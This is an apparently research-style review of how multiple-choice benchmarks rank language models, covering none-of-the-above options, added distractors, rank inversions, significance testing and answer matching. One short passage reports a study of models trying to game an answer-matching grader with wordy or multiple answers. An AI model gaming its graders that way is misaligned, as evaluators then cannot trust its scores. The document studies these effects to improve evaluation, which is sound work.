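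The explanation that models settle for the least wrong option has the most direct support, from the yes-or-no tests and from the effect of similar distractors on HotpotQA, but it describes what models do better than it explains why. A model might rank options without rejecting any because it learned from exams that one is always right, or because it learned from instruction training to give the user one of the options offered. Either cause would produce the bias seen when questions are hidden, the extra avoidance after medical training and the benefit of telling models that the answer may be missing.

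A better experiment would give the base and instruction-trained versions of one model the same expert-checked questions, with NOTA as an option, and vary how often NOTA is right. If the instruction-trained version avoided NOTA more at every frequency, instruction training would be the likelier cause. If both versions avoided it equally until they had seen it be right several times, the likelier cause would be a learned expectation that NOTA is rarely right.

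Reasoning models need the same test in subjects where they can't calculate the answer. GPT-5-mini usually abstained when it should have in Kim and Jung's mathematics experiment, but at low reasoning effort it chose NOTA on only 64.1% of the questions in *ReMedQA*. The two tests differ in subject, wording and the quality of the altered questions, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

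## When the order of models changes

Models differ in how readily they choose "none of the above" (NOTA) and in how much accuracy they lose when options are added. If the leading model loses more accuracy than its rival between two versions of the same questions, the rival can overtake it, which is called a rank inversion.

### An example with two models

Suppose model A knows the answers to 50% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Model B knows only 40%, but on the other questions it has an independent 50% chance of ruling out each distractor before it guesses. The know-or-guess model and the elimination formula give these expected scores:

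| Options | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.5% | 68.1% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| 6 | 58.3% | 59.7% |
| 7 | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| 11 | 54.5% | 50.9% |

Model B scores higher with up to six options, and model A with seven or more. Ruling out wrong options helps B less on longer lists, so A's extra knowledge matters more.

Correcting for chance can't prevent the inversion, because it rescales both models' scores in the same way. B's corrected score is 54.1% with five options and 46.0% with eleven, while A's is 50.0% in both cases.

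### Taking away the benefit of elimination

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tested something close to this on real models. They pooled the options from several questions about the same passage or subject into one list and asked the model to match each question with its answer. On MMLU-Pro, for example, three ten-option questions shared a list of 30. A model that recognises the right answer should still find it, but one that relied on ruling out a question's own distractors has many more to rule out. They call the accuracy lost this way the "elimination credit".

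The loss varied widely between models. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, it was 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 24 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The models answered with little or no reasoning, so these losses may be larger than they would be in normal use.

On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 26B led Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 3.4 points with the original option lists (72.5% to 69.1%) and trailed it by 7.9 with the shared lists (51.8% to 59.7%). The test had almost 12,000 questions, so both gaps are more than five times their standard error. Some questions may have more than one correct option on a shared list, but that would lower both models' scores, so it is less likely to explain the reversal than the drop in both scores.

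A second clear case comes from MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images. InternVL3-8B led Qwen3.5-4B by 6.3 points with the original lists but trailed it by 4.8 points with the shared lists. It fell from fourth of nine models to last.

One of the paper's examples is weaker. On QuALITY, gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points and then trailed it by 2.1. Eltahir and colleagues found that rebuilding the groups at random could move a score by up to 3 points, and they say they don't interpret smaller differences, which would include the 2.1-point gap.

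A shared list also changes the task, since the model must answer several questions together and can use each option only once. To test whether this caused the losses, the researchers replaced the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated groups. Every text model then scored at least as well on QuALITY as it had with ordinary multiple choice. The losses therefore came from the plausible options, not the format.

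### From five options to eleven

Song and colleagues varied the length of ordinary lists. When "something else" was never correct, the models in two pairs swapped order. The table gives the first model's lead over the second in each pair, in percentage points, with an approximate standard error.

| Problems | Models | Lead with 5 options | Lead with 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 over Llama 8B | 6.3 ± 3.2 | −2.7 ± 3.6 |
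| bAbI | Gemma 7B over GPT-3.5 | 11.3 ± 4.0 | −13.0 ± 3.7 |

These errors treat the two models' results as independent. If the models' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ on n questions, the standard error of the gap is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n)

A gap usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. Both gaps have to pass that test, in opposite directions, to establish an inversion. A significant change in the gap isn't enough, because a lead can shrink from 10 points to 2 without reversing.

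The evidence for the inversion on GSM8K is weak. GPT-3.5's lead with five options is barely twice its standard error, and Llama 8B's lead with eleven is less than one standard error, so Llama 8B may have caught up with GPT-3.5 without overtaking it. On bAbI, the gaps are 2.8 and 3.5 times their standard errors, so both are significant by the usual test and the inversion holds.

### Looking through many pairs

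The usual significance test is too lenient when someone searches many pairs of models for inversions. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference 19.2% of the time. In real results from six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correcting for the number of comparisons, and 3 did afterward.

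Five models and two sets of problems give 20 pairs to check in the version where "something else" was never correct. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, would require a gap of about three standard errors. Gemma's lead with five options is slightly smaller than that. But the same two models also changed order on bAbI when the correct answer could be anywhere on the list, with Gemma going from 9.3 points ahead to 15.0 behind. The change in order is therefore probably real for these problems and these lists, though a new set of distractors could give a different result.

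### Why the totals aren't enough

Both models answered the same questions, so the standard errors above could be too large or too small. What matters is how often the models disagreed. If one model alone is right on a share b of the questions and the other alone on a share c, the gap is b − c and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

With five options on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 answered 251 of the 300 problems correctly and Llama 8B answered 232, a lead of 6.3 points for GPT-3.5. Whether this lead is significant depends on how much the two models' failures overlap. At one extreme, GPT-3.5 could have solved everything that Llama solved plus 19 more. The standard error of the lead would be 1.4 points, and the lead would be very convincing. At the other extreme, the two models could have never failed on the same problem. GPT-3.5 alone would be right on 68 problems and Llama alone on 49, the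 standard error would be 3.6 points, and the lead wouldn't be significant.

The published totals are the same in both cases, so a proper test needs each model's result on every question. Testing whether the gap between the models changed requires four results per question, one for each model with each list length. Song and colleagues used paired tests to compare two formats for the same model, not to compare two models.

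Pairing models' results by question usually makes the estimated gap between them more precise, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six small models, pairing reduced the standard error of a gap from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but the number of model pairs that differed significantly before correction stayed the same.

### When nearly everyone scores full marks

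The largest apparent reversals come from Lee and Son's test, in which models had to find a faulty Korean sentence. With four options from the easy pool, EXAONE-4.0-32B scored 99.8% and A.X-4.0 scored 97.7%. With a hundred options, A.X-4.0 scored 95.1%, but EXAONE fell to 71.4% and went from second of five models to last.

The four-option result is a ceiling effect. When a test is too easy, models of quite different ability all score close to the maximum, and their order depends on a few questions. All five models scored at least 97.7% with four options. The test had only 30 faulty sentences, so EXAONE's lead over A.X-4.0 equalled about two-thirds of one sentence.

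With four options, Lee and Son's 95% confidence interval for A.X-4.0's chance-corrected score was 92.8% to 101.0%, which includes EXAONE's score. (They didn't cut the intervals off at 100%.) With a hundred options, the intervals were 88.4% to 101.8% for A.X-4.0 and 57.8% to 84.5% for EXAONE. The evidence therefore shows that A.X-4.0 went from a near-tie to a clear lead, but not that EXAONE was ever better.

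In the full pool, a different pair of models also changed order. HyperCLOVAX-Think led A.X-4.0 by 92.6% to 89.0% with four options, a gap well within the uncertainty from so few sentences, but trailed it by 21.2% to 56.6% with a hundred. HyperCLOVAX-Think was still slightly ahead with ten options but behind with fifty. An increase from four options to ten, like the one between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, would not have revealed the change.

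Today's leading models are in a similar position on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by two questions. If longer lists of options lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by just over one percentage point more than Gemini 3.8 Flash's, the order would change. Because the original lead is so small, this change would be weak evidence about either model.

### Rankings with "none of the above"

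Making NOTA the correct answer also changes the order of models. In Tam and colleagues' test of 28 models, DeepSeek-V3 ranked third on normal questions, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B, but first when NOTA was correct. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash on normal questions (88.0% against 85.7%) but lower when NOTA was correct (38.4% against 50.2%). Claude 3 Haiku fell the furthest, from joint 13th to 23rd.

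Some of these changes in order could arise because some models choose NOTA more readily. The expected score with random replacement is a fairer comparison, because favouring NOTA doesn't help a guesser. On that measure, DeepSeek-V3 would still be first, ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 0.9 points, and Gemini 1.5 Flash would lead Claude 3.5 Haiku by about 1.5. These two changes therefore hold when questions where NOTA is wrong are also counted, although the gaps are much smaller.

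The order of the models hardly changed when NOTA was a distractor. Tam and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the models' scores in this condition and their normal scores. The rank correlation with the normal results, calculated from the published scores, is 0.99 with NOTA as a distractor and 0.92 with NOTA as the key.

### What a high correlation can hide

A rank correlation of 0.92 sounds like near-perfect agreement, but it leaves room for large moves. The usual measure, Spearman's ρ, is

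ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is how many places each one moved. With 28 models, ρ falls by only 0.03 when one model moves ten places and the ten models it passes each move one place.

The correlation is high partly because the models differ so much in ability. Tam and colleagues' scores on normal questions range from 25.0% to 93.4%, and almost any exam would rank Gemini 2.0 Flash above a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Many easy comparisons like that one keep the correlation high even when models with similar scores change places. The top eight models were within 5.4 points of one another on normal questions. Among those eight, the rank correlation is 0.86 with NOTA as a distractor and 0.69 with NOTA as the key. Even with NOTA as a distractor, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from fifth to eighth.

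The results on shared lists show the same pattern. The rank correlation on MMLU-Pro was 0.96, even though Gemma 4 26B clearly lost its lead over Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the three image and video tests, where the models were closer, the correlations were 0.65 to 0.82. Someone choosing between two similar models needs to know whether that pair changes places, which an overall correlation can't show.

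### Most pairs keep their order

Across both sets of problems and all three versions of Song and colleagues' test, only 8 of the 60 pairs of models changed order between five options and eleven. Four of those came from bAbI with "something else" always correct, where four of the five models scored 15% or less with eleven options, so the order among them meant little.

When Eltahir and colleagues increased the number of QuALITY questions sharing a list from three to six, five models kept the same order of accuracy throughout.

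Small changes in the number of options may affect similar models almost equally. *SinhalaMMLU* (2025), a Sinhala-language benchmark, removed one distractor at random from five-option school exam questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 6.02 points and GPT-4o gained 5.46, so the gap between them changed by only about half a point.

### Compared with changing the order of the options

Moving the options around can change rankings as much as adding more options. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested 11 open models on MMLU and read their answers from token probabilities. When every correct answer was at B, Llama 2 7B Chat rose from tenth place to second. Their summary gives this eight-place shift as the largest, but in their detailed results the base version of Llama 2 7B went from last to first when every correct answer was at A. Evidently because of a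 strong bias towards A, its accuracy rose from 41.8% to 66.4%.

These are extreme cases, because no normal exam puts every correct answer in the same place. Alzahrani and colleagues also tried ordinary shuffling on three subjects. Yi-6B fell from third to ninth, and about 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. However, the three subjects have only about 300 questions in total, and fewer than 5 points separated fourth place from ninth after shuffling, so chance could account for many of those changes.

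Counting the pairs that changed order gives a rough comparison between the different experiments.

| Change to the test | Models | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 11 options, "something else" never correct (Song and colleagues) | 5, on two sets of problems | 2 of 20 |
| 10 to 30 options on shared lists, MMLU-Pro (Eltahir and colleagues) | 11 | 3 of 55 |
| 10 to 30 options on shared lists, MMMU-Pro (Eltahir and colleagues) | 9 | 8 of 36 |
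| NOTA as a distractor (Tam and colleagues) | 28 | 10 of 378 |
| NOTA as the key (Tam and colleagues) | 28 | 42 of 378 |
| Correct answer always at A (Alzahrani and colleagues) | 11 | 15 of 55 |
| Correct answer always at D (Alzahrani and colleagues) | 11 | 4 of 55 |

These shares depend heavily on how closely matched the models were, so we can't tell from them which change matters most. The position of the correct answer probably matters less for the strongest models now than it did for those 11, most of which had 13 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-5.2's MMLU score in English varied by only 3.6 points with that position, whereas Llama 2 7B's varied by 43. Alzahrani and colleagues also found that some changes, such as leaving the name of the subject out of the prompt, barely affected the ranking.

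A tester can deal with order effects by averaging over several random orders. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, argues that a ranking meant to reflect ability shouldn't depend on arbitrary choices such as the prompt format. The order of the options is arbitrary, but their number is less so, because a longer list requires a model to reject more alternatives. Models A and B in the first example would still change rank between six and seven options, however many orders the tester averaged over.

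## What a multiple-choice score says about knowledge and reasoning

Even a stable ranking is useful only if the scores measure the ability a tester cares about. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about that ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

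A question from MMLU-Pro shows why a correct answer can be hard to interpret. Nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature, and the model must give the total change in entropy. The gas gains 2.88 joules per kelvin and its surroundings lose the same amount, so the total is zero. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that "0" is the only one of the ten options without a unit. A model could choose it because it understands the physics, or just because it looks different from the others. It could also calculate 2.88, fail to find that among the options and reconsider. Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 and chose 3.2, the closest option.

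### Five abilities in one score

A multiple-choice score mixes at least five abilities, and different changes to the test bear on each.

| Ability | Change that bears on it most directly |
|---|---|
| Producing the answer | Remove the options |
| Recognising the answer | Show one option at a time and ask whether it is correct |
| Eliminating wrong options | Add distractors, or make them more tempting |
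| Rejecting the whole list | Replace the right answer with "none of the above" (NOTA) |
| Following the answer format | Change the rule for reading the reply |

A model that could correctly judge any single option could always find the right one on a list by checking each in turn, as Chandak and colleagues note. But a model can rank the right answer first without being able to judge whether it is correct. If a question has only one right answer, a model that could always produce it could also judge any option by comparing it with that answer. Choosing from a list is therefore the easiest of the three tasks, at least for a model that never makes mistakes.

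Models sometimes answer a question correctly in their own words but get it wrong in multiple choice, even though multiple choice is easier. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) compares multiple-choice and open-ended answers to the same questions about long audio recordings. Across five commercial models, the answer was right only in multiple choice in 19% of cases and only in the open-ended version in 6%. In another 39%, the open-ended answer earned partial credit, so these cases fit neither group. All five models answered one question correctly in their own words, but four of them chose a more dramatic distractor in the multiple-choice version.

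### Does a lower score mean the model wasn't reasoning?

A drop in a model's score after a change to the options does not necessarily mean that the model had only been matching patterns. The Decoder drew that conclusion in its headline about the medical experiment by Bedi and colleagues, in which "none of the above" replaced the right answer.

The clinician's check of the 68 altered questions largely rules out ambiguity as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out a bias against choosing NOTA. A model could have reached the right diagnosis, not found it among the options and chosen the closest one instead of NOTA.

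Asking the same 68 questions without options would help explain why a model failed to choose "none of the above". If it gave the right answer unaided, it would have trouble with selecting the option. If it also failed without options, it had probably relied on the options in the original version.

A fall in score is therefore good evidence of poor reasoning only if the altered question still has exactly one defensible answer, the scoring program can read the reply, the model has been told that it may reject all the options, and the model also fails to solve the problem without options. GPT-3.5's 12-point loss on GSM8K doesn't meet the last condition, because its written working hardly changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure to reject wrong sums doesn't meet the third, because it rejected nearly all of them once told that the answer might be missing.

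A model that can't solve a problem without answer options may still reason its way to the right one when they are given. Someone who doesn't know how to solve x³ + x = 68 can try each option and find that 4 works. This is valid reasoning, but it is a different skill from solving the equation, and it doesn't help a user who has no list of possible answers.

### How reasoning models use the options

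Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from seeing the options. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. If A_MC is a model's multiple-choice accuracy and A_free is its accuracy without options, their measure of "exploitation" is

E = (A_MC − 1/N) − A_free × (1 − 1/N)

This is the same as subtracting the know-or-guess prediction from the multiple-choice score, treating A_free as the share of answers the model knows. A negative E means the options did more harm than good. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 79.6% on GSM8K without options. With five options, the prediction is 83.7%, which matches its score when the right answer was always listed, so E is zero. With eleven options, the prediction is 81.5% and the score was 71.7%, so E is −9.8 points.

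In Raman and colleagues' test, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and reasoning models generally gained more than others. Choosing the option closest to a calculated value wasn't the main cause of these gains, since it accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

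Some of the gap probably comes from strict marking. The grading program rounded the correct answer to as many significant figures as the model had given, then required an exact match. A model that answered 3.21 when the official answer was 3.2 would get no credit, although it would easily pick 3.2 from a list. The true benefit of the options is therefore probably smaller than 30 to 40 points.

Whether models reasoned before or after seeing the options also mattered. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-answer performance when models reasoned first and then had to choose as soon as they saw the options. This is hard to arrange for models that always reason before replying, because they can reason again when the options appear. The Qwen3 models allow a cleaner test, since their reasoning can be switched off for the second step. They gained more from seeing the options before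 reasoning than any of the non-reasoning models did.

### Answering without the question

Another way to study the options is to hide the question from the model. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the options themselves or from the model having seen the question in training.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks. All 12 models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. Reasoning helped less when the question was hidden, significantly raising accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the question was shown.

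The models' written reasoning contained some shallow tricks. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the trick stopped working.

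More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the question. On ARC, when a model guessed the question and then chose correctly, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Working out a question from its possible answers takes knowledge, so a high options-only score doesn't prove that a benchmark is useless. It also doesn't show that a model ignores the question when it has one. However, Balepur and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose.

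Adding NOTA makes the options less revealing. In Raman and colleagues' options-only test, reasoning models led the others by 12.6 points, but by only 5.3 when NOTA replaced a random option. The reasoning models chose NOTA 55.8% of the time, although it was correct only a quarter of the time, and some wrote that the question looked like a trick. In *ReMedQA*, GPT-5-mini and two other models chose NOTA on only 2% to 16% of questions they couldn't see. A model's tendency to choose NOTA evidently depends on the subject, the wording and the prompt, so a single test can't establish it.

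### Is a harder test a better one?

Mistakes in a test lower scores, so a version with lower scores isn't necessarily a better test. Suppose one model knows 90% of the answers and another knows 80%, and a careless revision makes a tenth of the questions impossible to get right. If the damage is spread evenly, the scores fall to 81% and 72%. The test now looks harder and seems to leave more room for improvement, but the gap between the models has shrunk from 10 points to 9. Bayram warns against reading lower scores on the Turkish questions as a sign of a better test, because some of the borrowed options may have been correct.

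More distractors don't necessarily remove shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on held-out questions. It scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. Corrected for chance, those scores are about 19% and 34%, so shortcuts helped the model more with MMLU-Pro's ten options than with MMLU's four.

Raman and colleagues mostly found the opposite. After a similar correction, nearly all their non-reasoning models, and many of their reasoning models, gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's. The results probably differ because Raman and colleagues didn't train their models for the task. GPT-4-Turbo wrote most of MMLU-Pro's added distractors, and a model trained on thousands of them can learn what they have in common. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options. The weakness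 therefore matters most for models whose training included similar questions.

Better evidence for a new version would be closer agreement with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity). A good test should also agree less closely with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). A lower average score is not evidence of either kind of validity.

### Free answers checked against a reference

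An alternative is to remove the options and grade what the model writes. In answer matching, the model is given only the question, and a second model checks whether its reply means the same as a reference answer. The second model doesn't have to solve the problem, so its task is easier than grading without a reference answer.

Chandak and colleagues compared several methods using Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. A rule-based program could check the final answers, so they knew which were right. They measured each method's agreement with that program using Scott's π:

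π = (P − C)/(1 − C), where C = m² + (1 − m)²

Here P is the share of cases in which two graders agree, C is the agreement expected by chance, and m is the average share of answers that the two graders mark correct. Perfect agreement gives a π of 1. If 70% of answers are right, a grader that marks everything correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but its π is −0.18.

| Method | Agreement with the checking program (π) |
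|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities of the options' text, showing only the question | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judge each option separately, with every judgement required to be right | 0.43 |
| Free answer, judged by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Free answer, matched to a reference by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Free answer, matched to a reference by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

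When ordinary multiple-choice results and free answers disagreed, the model had chosen the right option but given a wrong free answer in about 85% of cases. People also graded free answers from four models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Recent matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as two people agreed with each other, while multiple-choice results agreed with the human grader much less.

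The comparison somewhat favours answer matching, because the matching model graded the same reply as the person or program, whereas a multiple-choice answer is a new attempt at the question. If a model gets a problem right only some of the time, its two attempts can differ in correctness even when both are free answers. Grading a second free answer would show how much of the disagreement comes from variation between attempts.

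Across 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and it cost less with some smaller matchers. The tested models wrote longer replies when they were given options. They typically solved the problem first and, if their answer wasn't listed, tried again or went through the options one by one.

The change of method affected rankings. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell considerably, while some of OpenAI's smaller models rose. On GPQA Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model reached only about 60%. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's best models may do much better.

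### Where answer matching fails

Many multiple-choice questions can't be reused as free-answer questions, because it's unclear how specific the answer should be or because they have several right answers. Removing these questions cut Chandak and colleagues' data by more than half. Law, psychology and history lost many questions, so the free-answer version of MMLU-Pro covers a narrower range of knowledge than the original.

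A reference answer can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges relying only on a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference leaves out. Averaging several judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

Models might also fool the matcher, which Chandak and colleagues didn't test. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) prompted GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B to write wordy replies, or to give several answers when unsure. Neither tactic had meaningful success. Both worked better when the matcher scored answers on a continuous scale than when it marked them right or wrong, so right-or-wrong grading is safer. However, these were fairly weak models following a prompt, and a model trained to maximise its grade might find a better tactic.

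### The case for keeping multiple choice

Multiple choice is still the easiest format to mark consistently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own rankings with those from HELM, a large public collection of test results. On four free-answer benchmarks that required an exact match, the average rank correlation was only 0.25, probably because models formatted their replies differently. On the other ten benchmarks it was 0.74, and the multiple-choice rankings agreed well. The comparison covered only three models, so without ties each correlation had to be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

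Multiple-choice tests can also be very short. Fei and colleagues found that 41 carefully chosen questions ranked models in much the same order as their full set of 31,554. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.85, which means that about 92% of the pairs of models were in the same order in both.

Removing the answer options often leaves the ranking of models unchanged even when it changes their scores. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search about that day's BBC news. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with five options and 70% to 71% without options. Guessing on the missed questions would raise 71% only to about 77%, so the options helped in other ways too, perhaps by suggesting what to search for. The six chatbots ranked in the same order with and without options, whichever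 of three models graded the free-form answers. Without options, accuracy fell by 22 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest chatbot, and by 11 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Agreement between multiple-choice and open-ended scores is less certain among models of similar ability. In *OmniVCBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.96 across 11 models. Among the four proprietary models, the ordinary correlation was only 0.21, although four models are too few for a reliable estimate. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, the Kendall correlation between the two kinds of ranking on questions about images ranged from 0.09 on one dataset to 0.67 on another.

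Multiple-choice scores also can't be converted into free-answer scores by subtracting a fixed amount. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), five models scored an average of 9.2 points higher on MMLU with options than without. On a test of whether models resist agreeing with a user's mistaken views, the gap was 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 for Anthropic's Opus.

Multiple choice therefore works well for tracking large differences cheaply and for testing tasks that involve picking from a list, such as sorting customers' requests. Most uses don't involve such a choice. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple-choice questions. Claims about what a model can tell a user need evidence from free answers, at least on a sample of the questions. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting both multiple-choice and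 answer-matching scores, because a model that did well only with answer matching might be fooling the matcher.

### What testers should report

A multiple-choice score is hard to interpret without the number of options and, if "none of the above" is among them, the share of questions on which it is correct. Testers should report both, along with raw and chance-corrected accuracy. The corrected figure assumes blind guessing, so it shouldn't replace the raw one. Testers should also say how they extracted answers from the replies, what they did with unreadable replies, and whether the model saw the options before reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend testing a model's ability to follow the format separately, or allowing it to retry.

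Measuring how well a model uses NOTA requires both its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. Raman and colleagues' figures for the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model imply that it chose NOTA on 58% of the questions where NOTA was correct and 6% of those where it was incorrect. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguished the two kinds of question, was therefore about 1.76. A model with rates of 80% and 18% would have almost the same d′ but would be much readier to choose NOTA. On a test where NOTA was always correct, the second model would score 22 points higher.

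Subject experts should check every added option before any model sees it. Testers should shuffle the options and average over several orders.

Finally, comparisons should use paired tests, which need the result for each question. In Bayram's experiment, GPT-6 Astra lost 115 correct answers and gained 11 when the list of options grew. McNemar's test uses only these 126 changes. If gains and losses were equally probable, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 5 in 10²³. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in accuracy is 8.5 to 12.7 points. The fall is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test doesn't identify its cause. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16% used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty to compare results.

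### Isolating the effect of extra options

Bayram's comparison couldn't separate the effect of extra options from the effects of their order and letters, because all of these changed together. Bayram has designed an experiment with four versions of each question to separate these effects, but hasn't run it.

| Version | Arrangement of the options |
|---|---|
| Original | Five options in their original order, A to E |
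| Appended | The original five stay at A to E, with five borrowed options at F to J |
| Interleaved | The borrowed options are mixed in, but the original five keep their relative order |
| Shuffled | All ten options are in random order |

Comparing the original and appended versions would show the effect of adding options without moving the existing ones. The interleaved version changes the original options' letters and positions, and the shuffled version also changes their relative order. Bayram would fix the random orders before testing and rerun the shuffled version alongside the others, so that changes to the model over time couldn't affect the comparison. The analysis would group repeated versions of the same question, because ten shuffles of 981 questions aren't 9,810 separate questions.

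In the appended version, every right answer is in the first half of the list, so a model that prefers early options would lose less accuracy than it would on an ordinary ten-option test. The design doesn't show whether a borrowed option is tempting or correct, so Bayram wants independent experts to check the options before anyone claims that the longer test is harder for a good reason. Adding a fifth version with only the original five options, shuffled, would show how much the model had benefited from their original order, which it may have seen in training.
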